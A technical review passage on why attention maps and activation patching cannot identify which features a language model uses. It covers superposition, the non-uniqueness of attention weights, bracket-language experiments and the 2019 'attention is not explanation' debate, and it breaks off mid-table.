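# Limits of attention visualisation and causal tracing for identifying the features behind model behaviour

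## Attention, activations and features: the terms needed

Attention visualisation and causal tracing are techniques from mechanistic interpretability, which aims to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Here the models are language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An attention map is a table of numbers showing which earlier words one part of the model draws on when it processes a given word. In causal tracing, researchers disrupt the model's processing of a text, then restore it piece by piece to find where restoring it brings back the right answer.

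Attention visualisation and causal tracing both point to places in a model. A place usually carries many pieces of information at once, and neither technique by itself shows which piece the model used. Several newer methods try to identify it. The best known is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of a few learned patterns. Following a single sentence through a model introduces most of the terms needed to compare these methods.

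### One prompt on its way through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model first splits it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words: The, Space, Need, le, is, in, the, city, of. It then predicts the tenth token. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) ran this prompt, and the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When they added random noise to the vectors for the four tokens of "The Space Needle", the probability fell to 0.001.

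The answer depends on the name, but the model predicts it at the last token, "of", so some part of the model has to carry information from the name to that token.

Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step as

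$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at token position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is what the layer's attention heads add, and $m_i^{(l)}$ is what its multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network inside the larger one, adds. The running vector $h$ is called the residual stream. An activation is any vector the model computes at one layer and one position, so $h$, $a$ and $m$ are all activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

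An attention head can draw only on its own position and earlier ones, and an MLP layer works on each position separately. So "le" is the first position where the model can represent the whole name, and only attention heads can move information from there to "of", possibly through positions in between.

Layers only add to the residual stream, so at any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier heads and MLP layers have written at that position, leaving aside a rescaling step between layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Later layers read what earlier layers have written, which stays in the stream until another layer cancels it. The channel is crowded because an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer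 model, 100 neurons have written to the stream for each of its dimensions.

### Attention heads: where and what

A layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and add their results together. The output of one head at position $i$ is

$$\text{head}(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\, x_j$$

The vector $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ as it enters the layer. The matrix $W_V$ compresses it to a short vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers, and $W_O$ maps the result back to full width. The number $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the share of the head's attention at position $i$ that goes to position $j$. The shares for each $i$ are non-negative and sum to one. The head therefore takes a weighted average of the earlier residual vectors, each transformed by the same matrix.

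The weights come from two other matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$:

$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the head's short vectors and softmax is a function that turns a list of scores into positive shares of one. Elhage and colleagues therefore split a head in two. The QK circuit, built from $W_Q$ and $W_K$, decides where the head attends. The OV circuit, built from $W_O$ and $W_V$, decides what it copies from there. Suppose that a head at "of" gives "le" a weight of 0.7. The QK circuit produced the 0.7. What arrives at "of" is 0.7 times $W_O W_V x_{\text{le}}$, and that could be the tower's location, the fact that a name has just ended, or very little of anything.

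Separating the QK and OV circuits lets one study what a head writes while holding fixed where it attends. To do this, one can run a model once, record all its attention weights, and run it again with the weights frozen at those values. In a model with a single attention layer and no MLP layers, the output scores are then a linear function of the input tokens. The split also predicts a particular kind of mistake, which Elhage and colleagues often found in their one-layer models. A head that has learned the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep" and raises the probability of "mind" or "bay". But the OV circuit receives information only from "keep", so it raises both endings whichever preposition the head started from. The model therefore also becomes more likely to produce "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". In deeper models, where a head attends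 and what it writes are harder to separate, because the QK circuit of a later head takes in whatever earlier layers have written.

An MLP layer multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the residual stream. The entries between the two matrices are the layer's neurons. Because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, individual neurons are natural units to study. In the residual stream, nothing singles out the individual coordinates. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices that read from it and write to it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no reason to expect any particular coordinate to mean anything.

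### Activation patching

Activation patching runs a model three times: on the original input, on a changed input, and on the changed input again with one activation replaced by its value from the first run. If the replacement moves the output back towards the original answer, that activation carried something the answer depends on.

Causal tracing, as Meng and colleagues use the term, is activation patching in which the changed run has noise added to the subject's name. Researchers also patch in the opposite direction, putting an activation from the changed run into the intact one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions test different things. Restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back, while damaging it tests whether it is necessary. When an answer requires two activations together,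 restoring only one of them does not bring the answer back, but damaging either one disrupts it.

Their guide also explains that activations hold several kinds of information at once. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", they record that the sentence is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence states a fact about a location. The choice of the second prompt determines which of these the experiment tests. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" tests where the model represents the language, and patching from "The Louvre is in" tests where it represents the landmark. Patching misses any part of the model that does the same thing in both runs. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it can find the parts that distinguish the two politicians, but it will miss a part that determines that the answer must be a country.

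A careful pair of prompts therefore greatly narrows down the information being tested, but the swap itself is usually coarse. It replaces the whole residual stream vector at a position, or the whole output of a head or an MLP layer, including anything else that differs between the runs. Researchers can also patch single neurons or single patterns from a sparse autoencoder, but they first have to decide what these finer units are.

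### Features as directions

Researchers usually call each piece of information in an activation a feature. At "le", the residual stream might hold features for English text, the end of a name, towers and Seattle. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, say that a feature's activity should predict the presence of some concept, and that changing the feature should change the behaviour connected with that concept.

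Most work assumes that a feature is a direction in activation space. An activation is then approximately a sum,

$$h \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + \dots$$

in which each $w_k$ is a fixed direction and each $f_k$ says how strongly feature $k$ is present in this text at this position. To measure a feature, one projects the activation onto its direction. To strengthen it, one adds more of the direction. This is the linear representation hypothesis, and it works well enough that simple linear classifiers find many concepts in activations and that adding a single direction can shift what a model writes. It doesn't hold everywhere. Some models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which no single direction captures. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that is good in some settings. They add that a direction which steers a behaviour, such as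 refusing a request, need not be the only representation of it in the model.

The term "feature" has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and used one in which a feature is roughly anything that a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron.

### Three features in two dimensions

A space with two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles to each other. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, by letting their directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Put three directions of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

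$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The dot product of any two of the three feature directions is −1/2. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the activation is $w_1$. Projecting it onto the three directions gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The two negative values are interference, meaning nonzero readings for features that are absent. A ReLU, a common nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the interference and leaves 1, 0, 0, so the values of all three features can be recovered here from an activation of only two numbers.

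This arrangement depends on the features being present one at a time. If features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, the readings after the ReLU are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which is the right pair at half strength. If all three are present equally, the directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when no feature is present, so no method of reading the activation can tell the two cases apart.

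Superposition therefore helps when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. When a network had two dimensions for five features that were nearly always present, it gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. As the researchers made the features rarer, the network began to store additional ones in overlapping directions. A purely linear network did not do this at any level of sparsity. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more directions than it has dimensions, with only a small overlap between any two. The view that large language models use superposition as much as these small networks do is widely held but remains a hypothesis.

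### Why one neuron or head may serve several functions

If the two coordinates of the plane are neurons, the first neuron takes the value 1 for the first feature and −1/2 for each of the others, so it responds to all three. A neuron or head that serves several unrelated functions is called polysemantic, and the standard explanation is superposition. In the best-known case, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

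The reverse doesn't follow, however. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features at right angles are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. A neuron can also look more mixed than it is. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for a question about password-cracking software and for a question about the author of a Gospel. It promotes the same token, "John", for these unrelated inputs, because the answers are John the Ripper and John the evangelist.

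The case is plainer for attention heads, because a head outputs a vector with many dimensions, which can carry several features at once. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes heads as "almost always polysemantic" and concludes that observing a head's activations is not normally enough to determine its functions. For example, the same head may do one job in a list of names and another in code.

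### Positions, components, features

An explanation of why the model answers "Seattle" can address three separate questions: which positions matter, which components matter, and which features matter. An answer about positions names a token, such as "le". An answer about components names a part of the architecture, such as an attention head or the MLP layer at a certain depth. An answer about features has to name a property of the tower, such as being in Seattle, and show that the model used that property rather than others, such as being a tower or being in the United States.

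An attention map helps answer the first question, for one head at a time. Patching layers and heads position by position helps answer the first two. Researchers can list every position and component and test each one, but Mueller and colleagues weigh this advantage against how little such units explain. A whole layer holds many features and plays many roles, so knowing that it matters doesn't show how it represents the relevant information. Directions are finer-grained, but there are infinitely many, so no search can try them all. To find the relevant ones, researchers have to train a classifier or a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations, which can introduce errors of its own.

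The question about features also assumes there are units to choose from. Ideally these would be a unique set of atomic features, not worth splitting further, but researchers disagree about whether such a set exists. They also disagree about where to look for good units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) treat neurons as the atomic units of computation in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition. Linsefors (2026) takes a position in between in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, and expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons.

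## What attention weights and whole-activation swaps leave out: the mathematics

Simple algebra with small numbers shows why neither an attention map nor a swap of a whole activation determines which features a model used, whatever the right units turn out to be. The examples treat features as directions at right angles to each other. They leave out biases and the rescaling step between layers, as Elhage and colleagues do.

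### Same attention weights, different features

In the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", suppose that a head at "of" gives a weight of 0.9 to "le" and 0.1 to "is", and next to nothing to the other positions. Suppose also that the residual stream has only three coordinates, for the features "tower", "in Seattle" and "present tense":

$$x_{\text{le}} = (1,\ 1,\ 0), \qquad x_{\text{is}} = (0,\ 0,\ 1)$$

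Three heads can have the same query and key weights, and therefore the same attention maps, but different OV circuits. A tower head keeps only the first coordinate of what it reads, so it writes (0.9, 0, 0) at "of". A location head keeps only the second, so it writes (0, 0.9, 0). A tense head multiplies the third coordinate by 10 and discards the others, so it writes 0.1 × (0, 0, 10) = (0, 0, 1).

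Only the location head writes information that later layers can use to predict "Seattle", but the map doesn't distinguish it from the other two. For the tense head, the map is misleading even about positions, since everything this head writes comes from the position with a weight of 0.1. Multiplying each weight by the length of the vector it scales corrects for that, but it doesn't separate the tower head from the location head, because each writes a vector of length 0.9 that comes from "le".

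### Same attention score, different reasons for it

The map also leaves open why a head attended to "le" in the first place. The answer lies in the scores that the QK circuit computes before the softmax. Write the residual stream at the current position $i$ as a sum of features $u_p$ with strengths $a_p$, and at the attended position $j$ as a sum of features $v_r$ with strengths $b_r$. The score is linear in each of the two vectors, so it splits into one term for every pair of features:

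$$s_{ij} = \sum_p \sum_r a_p\, b_r\, M_{pr}, \qquad M_{pr} = \frac{(W_Q u_p)\cdot(W_K v_r)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Suppose that the features "expects a place" and "preposition" are present at "of", and that "landmark" and "end of a name" are present at "le", all with strength 1. Two heads could then arrive at the same score as follows:

| Feature at "of" | Feature at "le" | Landmark head | Name-end head |
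|---|---|---|---|
| expects a place | landmark | 4 | −1 |
| expects a place | end of a name | 0 | 2 |
| preposition | landmark | 0 | 1 |
| preposition | end of a name | 0 | 2 |
| **Total score** | | **4** | **4** |

Removing "landmark" from the activation at "le" reduces the landmark head's score to 0 and leaves the name-end head's score at 4. Removing "end of a name" does the reverse. The two heads would also differ on other texts, such as at the end of a person's name, where there is no landmark and only the name-end head would score 4.

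The step from scores to weights also loses information. If "is" has a score of 1.8, which is 2.2 below the score for "le", then "le" gets about nine times as much weight, which gives the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 above. Scores of 104 and 101.8 would produce the same map. A feature that raises the scores of all positions equally therefore does not change the map.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use this expansion to explain attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with features from sparse autoencoders. These features never reproduce the residual stream perfectly, so the expansion also needs bias terms and an error term to add up to the score. The researchers note that positions compete in the softmax, so explaining why a head attended to one position may require explaining why it did not attend to others. They also note that many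 models rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, so the scores depend on position as well as on features.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, derive the same double sum but leave out the reconstruction error and the normalisation that the model applies before attention. In their experiments they normalise each feature separately, although the model normalises the whole vector. They ranked features by their attention scores with and without this separate normalisation in 128 heads of Google's Gemma-2-9B, and the average rank correlations at different depths were between 0.876 and 0.985. Normalising features separately therefore makes little difference to the ranking, although neither version reproduces the model's own normalisation.

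### One restored activation, several possible readouts

Activation patching changes the model's computation, so it gives causal evidence that an attention map cannot. But a swap of a whole activation has a similar ambiguity. Suppose that an activation in the intact run is

$$h = 2f_1 + 3f_2$$

where $f_1$ ("tower") and $f_2$ ("in Seattle") are perpendicular directions of length one, and that both features are absent from the damaged run. Restoring the activation adds both of them back. If later layers respond linearly, with weight $r_1$ on the first feature and $r_2$ on the second, the score for "Seattle" rises by $2r_1 + 3r_2$.

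Suppose a patch raises the "in Seattle" feature by 3 and the "tower" feature by 2, and the measured score for the answer rises by 3. A model that uses only "in Seattle", with a weight of 1, would produce this rise, and so would one that uses only "tower", with a weight of 1.5. A model with a weight of 3 on "tower" and −1 on "in Seattle" would also produce it, even though "in Seattle" then counts against the answer. In a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, one patch gives one equation for thousands of unknown weights.

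Later layers need not be linear either. If they multiply the two strengths and halve the product, the rise is again 3, but neither feature produces it alone.

Restoring only the $3f_2$ part would distinguish the first two models, because it would raise the score by 3 in one and leave it unchanged in the other. But the researcher must already know the direction $f_2$, and a wrong guess can still have a large effect. Restoring only the part of $h$ along the direction halfway between $f_1$ and $f_2$ raises the score by 2.5 in the model that reads "in Seattle" and by 3.75 in the model that reads "tower". The second increase is larger than the one from restoring the entire activation, which is one way a search for influential directions can select misleading ones.

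As with the Colosseum prompts, the second prompt determines what a patching experiment tests. Patching can distinguish the two models if that prompt differs from the first in only one property, because everything else then cancels. Suppose the second prompt names a tower in another city, so that "tower" keeps its strength of 2 and only "in Seattle" is missing. Restoring the activation now adds only $3f_2$, which raises the score by 3 in the model that reads the location and by 0 in the model that reads "tower". The researcher doesn't need to know either direction to run this test.

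Standard causal tracing does not match its two runs in this way, because adding noise to the name's vectors disturbs everything the name contributed, including both the tower and the city.

Even when two prompts differ in only one property, the patch isolates the effect of that property but not the direction that represents it. Moving the tower to another city might change both the "in Seattle" direction and a separate "on the Pacific coast" direction, and the measured effect would again be the sum over the two. Real pairs rarely differ in only one property, since two landmarks in different cities usually also differ in age, shape and fame.

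Liu and Deng's results suggest how unequal the effects of features at one position can be. They took sparse autoencoder features whose directions promote a coherent group of tokens, up to 100 at each of 16 layers in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted one feature at a time from the residual stream, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The median change in the score of the feature's top token was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer. When they instead subtracted another feature active at the same position, with a direction of nearly the same length, the median change was between 0.02 and 0.13. A whole-activation swap would have changed both features at once. The comparison somewhat favours the first group, because they tested each of those features on the text where it was most active and on its own top token, and did not match how strongly the two features were active.

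### Different attention weights, same output

The tower head and the location head had the same attention weights but different outputs. Different attention weights can also give the same output. For example, a head might copy one number from each of three positions, where the numbers are 0, 1 and 2. Weights of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give an output of 1, and so do weights of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The middle position gets the most attention in the first case and the least in the second, but the difference cannot affect any later layer.

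In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) worked out when different attention weights can give the same output. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. For $n$ positions, $T$ is the matrix whose rows are the transformed vectors, one per position, so a row of weights $a$ gives the output $aT$. The rank of $T$ is at most $d_v$, the length of the head's value vectors. When $n$ is larger than $d_v$, some nonzero row $\tilde a$ satisfies $\tilde a T = 0$, so $a + \tilde a$ gives the same output as $a$.

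The new weights must also sum to one, which uses up one more dimension, so the proof guarantees alternatives only when $n$ is greater than $d_v + 1$, which means at least 66 positions for a head with $d_v = 64$. The weights can't be negative either, but softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough change keeps them positive. The exception is a head that puts practically all its attention on one position, where alternatives exist only if the change takes weight only from that position. In the three-position example, the output is 0 only when all the weight is on the first position, but it is 1 when the weight is either all on the middle position or split evenly between the outer two.

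The Space Needle prompt has nine tokens, so this result gives no reason to doubt that its attention weights are unique in a head of normal size, but the tower head and the location head would still share an attention map. Both problems arise for long texts.

As a remedy, Brunner and colleagues propose "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that has no influence on the output. In the small example, both sets of weights reduce to (0, 0.2, 0.4). These sum to 0.6 rather than 1, so they are no longer shares, and in other cases some are negative. On Wikipedia texts of up to 128 tokens in BERT, a Google language model from 2018, effective and ordinary attention were identical below 64 tokens and grew less correlated as the texts became longer. Ordinary attention in BERT's middle layers peaks on the marker that separates two sentences, but effective attention does not. *On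 Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different version whose weights are unique and still form a probability distribution.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, found a gap in the original proof. The proof shows that alternative weights would give the same output, but not that the head's queries and keys could produce those weights. The head's table of scores for a whole text has a rank of at most $d_k$, the length of the key vectors, which rules out many alternatives. To test this, they trained a classifier on film reviews and built 1,000 alternative weight tables for each of a set of reviews with 66 to 128 tokens. Every alternative required a score table with a rank above 64, the highest the head could produce. The alternatives were sampled at random, so the test could have missed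 one that the head can produce. Bhardwaj and colleagues still conclude that attention weights can be non-unique, but the weights are closer to unique than the original proof suggests.

### Bracket languages: accurate models without the expected map

Training might still favour models whose attention maps reflect the task, even if the mathematics allows others. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined this on a task with a known solution. A Dyck language consists of strings of balanced brackets of several types, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. To decide which closing bracket may come next, a program normally keeps a stack of the open brackets and looks at the most recent one. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that attend to exactly this bracket.

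Wen and colleagues analysed transformers with two layers. They assumed that the first layer gives each bracket a vector $e$ that depends only on its type and its depth of nesting, and asked what the second layer must do to predict optimally at every length. A completed pair such as "()" has no bearing on what may follow, so the contributions of its two brackets to the attention output have to cancel. If they didn't, one could insert more and more copies of the pair until, after normalisation, their combined contribution drowned out the bracket that is still open. The model would then no longer know which closing bracket to predict. This leads to what Wen and colleagues call the balance condition:

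$$(e_{\text{open}} - e_{\text{close}})^\top\, W_K^\top W_Q\, (e_c - e_{c'}) = 0$$

Here $e_{\text{open}}$ and $e_{\text{close}}$ belong to any matching pair, and $c$ and $c'$ are any two closing brackets the head might attend from. The opening bracket may score higher or lower than its matching closing bracket, but the difference must be the same whichever closing bracket the head attends from.

The condition allows many attention patterns. Even uniform attention, which gives every position the same weight, satisfies it because all the scores are equal. The cancellation happens in the OV circuit, where matching brackets can contribute opposite vectors. For the text "[()", the contributions of "(" and ")" cancel, leaving that of "[" and a constant contribution from a token that marks the start. The MLP layer can then determine the type of the open bracket. The attention map is flat for every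 text, so it shows nothing about the brackets. When Wen and colleagues fixed the attention of such models to be uniform and trained the rest, the models reached over 99% accuracy.

Wen and colleagues prove that the balance condition is necessary for models that minimise squared error at every length, provided that normalisation doesn't remove any bracket's contribution. The condition is sufficient for a particular construction with linearly independent bracket vectors and a six-layer MLP. For near-optimal models trained on texts of limited length, they prove an approximate version, in which the leftover effect of a completed pair must be small compared with the total attention output.

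Wen and colleagues then trained ordinary two-layer models, with one head per layer, on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and nesting up to four deep. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but their attention maps typically did not show the stack. The maps also varied with the random starting weights. Wen and colleagues compared the maps from 40 training runs on one sequence by summing the squared differences between their entries. The average difference was 2.20 for models with position information and 2.27 for models without it, compared with 2.85 for randomly filled maps.

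Two other findings limit the conclusion. With the theorem's restricted first layer and one choice of bracket vectors, the average difference between maps fell to 0.24, so some architectures do lead to similar maps. The ordinary models also did much worse on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, so they had not fully learned the rule behind the language. Models that violated the balance condition less did better on these long sequences, and adding a training penalty that encouraged balance improved their performance. Measuring balance requires the value weights and the first layer's vectors as well as the attention scores, so a reader can't judge it from the attention map alone.

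Wen and colleagues also prove that inspecting a single weight matrix can fail to distinguish two different models. They consider a transformer with random weights that is wider than a given target transformer and has four times as many layers. With high probability, one can prune it (set some of its weights to zero) so that it closely approximates the target. Many of its layers then only pass their input along, and these layers can be at any depth. So for any weight matrix in the large network, there are two prunings that leave that matrix identical but approximate two different targets. The proof assumes targets with bounded weights, bounded inputs and a modified normalisation step. It shows that such networks exist but does not show that training produces them. Wen and colleagues add that their results do not contradict research that traces a circuit through a whole model.

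### Explanation maps that change while the output stays the same

The same freedom affects a type of map that researchers make by decoding activations. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. It also has an extra class token, from which a final classification step computes a score, or logit, for each class. To explain why the model classified an image as an elephant, researchers often apply this final step to every patch token and colour each patch by its "elephant" score, expecting high scores where the elephant is.

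Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, constructed a small model in which that depends on an arbitrary constant. Their image is a row of numbers, of which one is an object and the rest are background noise. They derived the optimal classifier for this task and found weights with which a single attention block computes it exactly. Every position receives equal attention, the value matrix multiplies what it copies by a constant $\alpha$ (and by the number of tokens), and the final step divides by $\alpha$ again. At the class token, $\alpha$ therefore cancels. But a patch token also keeps its own content, which the value matrix never multiplied. If $w_n$ is the evidence for a class in patch $n$ and $v$ is the sum of the evidence over all patches, then up to a constant for each class

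$$\text{class token} = \log v, \qquad \text{patch } n = \log\!\left(v + \frac{w_n}{\alpha}\right)$$

With evidence of 4 in the object patch and 1 in each of two background patches, $v$ is 6 and the scores are:

| $\alpha$ | Class token | Object patch | Background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 1.95 |
| −1 | 1.79 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| 100 | 1.79 | 1.80 | 1.79 |

The model's output is the same in all three rows, but the map highlights the object in the first, the background in the second and almost nothing in the third. Schaffer and colleagues prove that on average the object scores higher than the background for every positive $\alpha$ and lower for every $\alpha \le -1$, as long as the object's distribution differs from the background's. Because the logits are identical, training on them does not favour any one version. An attention map would not distinguish the versions either,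 because attention is uniform in all of them.

The model is simple, with one dimension, one object and one attention block. It needs a vector with at least one more coordinate than there are classes, and its patch tokens have no influence on the training loss. The theorem also doesn't predict which kind of map a real model will have, so Schaffer and colleagues measured how often the object outscored the background in pretrained vision models. The object scored higher in 98.4% of images for ViT-B/16, a standard classifier, but in only 2.0% to 4.3% for OpenAI's CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. Four of the classifiers also had inverted maps, with figures from 1.4% to 14.4%, although they classified images accurately.

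## Experiments that read, change or remove attention

The bracket models show that an accurate model can have uninformative attention maps. Only experiments can establish how far the maps of ordinary trained models reflect what those models use. In the best-known experiments, most of them from 2019, researchers compared attention maps with grammar, replaced or erased attention weights, trained models to produce misleading maps, and removed whole heads.

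### Heads that track grammar

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tested each of BERT's 144 attention heads as a parser, without further training. For every word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's guess, then checked the guesses against grammatical annotations of Wall Street Journal articles. Their baseline always picked the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word, using whichever distance worked best for each grammatical relation.

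| Relation | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| determiner to its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| direct object to its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| subject to its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| noun modifying another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| all relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Each figure is for the best of the 144 heads, and no single head did well at grammar as a whole. Some heads matched a relation closely even though BERT learned from plain text without grammatical labels. Another head linked mentions of the same person or thing, choosing a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. Matching identical words was correct 52% of the time, and a simple rule-based system 69%.

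*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presents a tool that draws such maps for any layer and head. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, it revealed heads that pick out verbs, items in a list, or the words behind an acronym. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey, also describes work that found less clear patterns, with BERT's attention weights between related words close to uniform.

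All of this research runs the model without changing it. If a head reliably attends from an object to its verb, the head's QK circuit can recognise the relation, but the model may not use what the head copies.

### Replacing and erasing weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights are a faithful explanation of a model's predictions, meaning that they reflect how the model reached each one. If so, they expected the weights to agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights to lead to different predictions.

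Their main models were bidirectional LSTMs, a recurrent design that was common before transformers. These models read a text word by word in both directions and update a running state, so their vector for each word can hold information from the whole text. A single attention layer then averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. The tasks included classifying film reviews, news articles and medical records, and answering questions about a text.

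Jain and Wallace measured a word's importance by its gradient, which is how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word, and by how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. They compared how attention and these two measures rank the words using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the LSTMs, depending on the dataset and class, and from 0.48 to 0.84 for simpler models that process each word separately before the attention layer. Jain and Wallace suspect that the difference arises because an LSTM mixes information from different words, so its vectors no longer represent the individual words that a heatmap colours. They don't treat either measure as the truth, but the two measures agreed better with each other than with attention.

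For the second property, they kept the rest of the model fixed and shuffled the attention weights at random. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In a negative review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the original weights emphasised "waste". Alternative weights emphasised "was", yet the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Such alternatives existed for many texts in every dataset. The clearest exception was recognising diabetes in patients' records, where a few words are enough to identify the condition and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

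In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked only whether attention weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, even if those vectors already mix information from several words. They took classifiers that sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and counted how often the predicted class changed.

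In recurrent models with attention over sentences, erasing the sentence with the highest weight usually affected the output more than erasing a random one. However, neither erasure changed the predicted class for 84% to 90% of the texts, and only erasing the highest-weighted sentence changed it for 8% to 12%. The class probably stayed the same so often partly because texts repeat information. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

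Serrano and Smith then erased attention weights from highest-ranked to lowest until the class changed. If attention's ranking were right, a few erasures should be enough. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words before attention, ranking by gradients instead changed the class with fewer erasures for more than half of the texts. In recurrent models with attention over hundreds of words, they often had to erase a large share of the weights before the class changed. It changed sooner in models that mixed information only between neighbouring words, and sooner still in models with no mixing. In the models with no mixing, attention generally ranked the words at least as well as the gradients did.

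### Why alternative weights do not settle the question

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the replaced weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce the replacements. The average film review in their data also has 179 words, so there were 179 weights to adjust and only one prediction to hold constant. Bhardwaj and colleagues later raised a similar objection to the proof that attention weights are not unique.

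Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the tasks needed attention. They trained models with equal weights on every word and compared their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that reflects both false alarms and misses, with those of the original models. On two news datasets, the scores fell by less than 0.01, so the original weights contributed little to performance there. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

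They then trained a rival model to match the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. On each of the four remaining datasets, the rival's weights differed substantially from the original's, but its F1 score was nearly the same, for example 0.906 instead of 0.902 on long film reviews. However, the weights could change less without affecting the predictions than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested.

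For their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this network too. The table shows its F1 scores on two sets of medical records and two of film reviews:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
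| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

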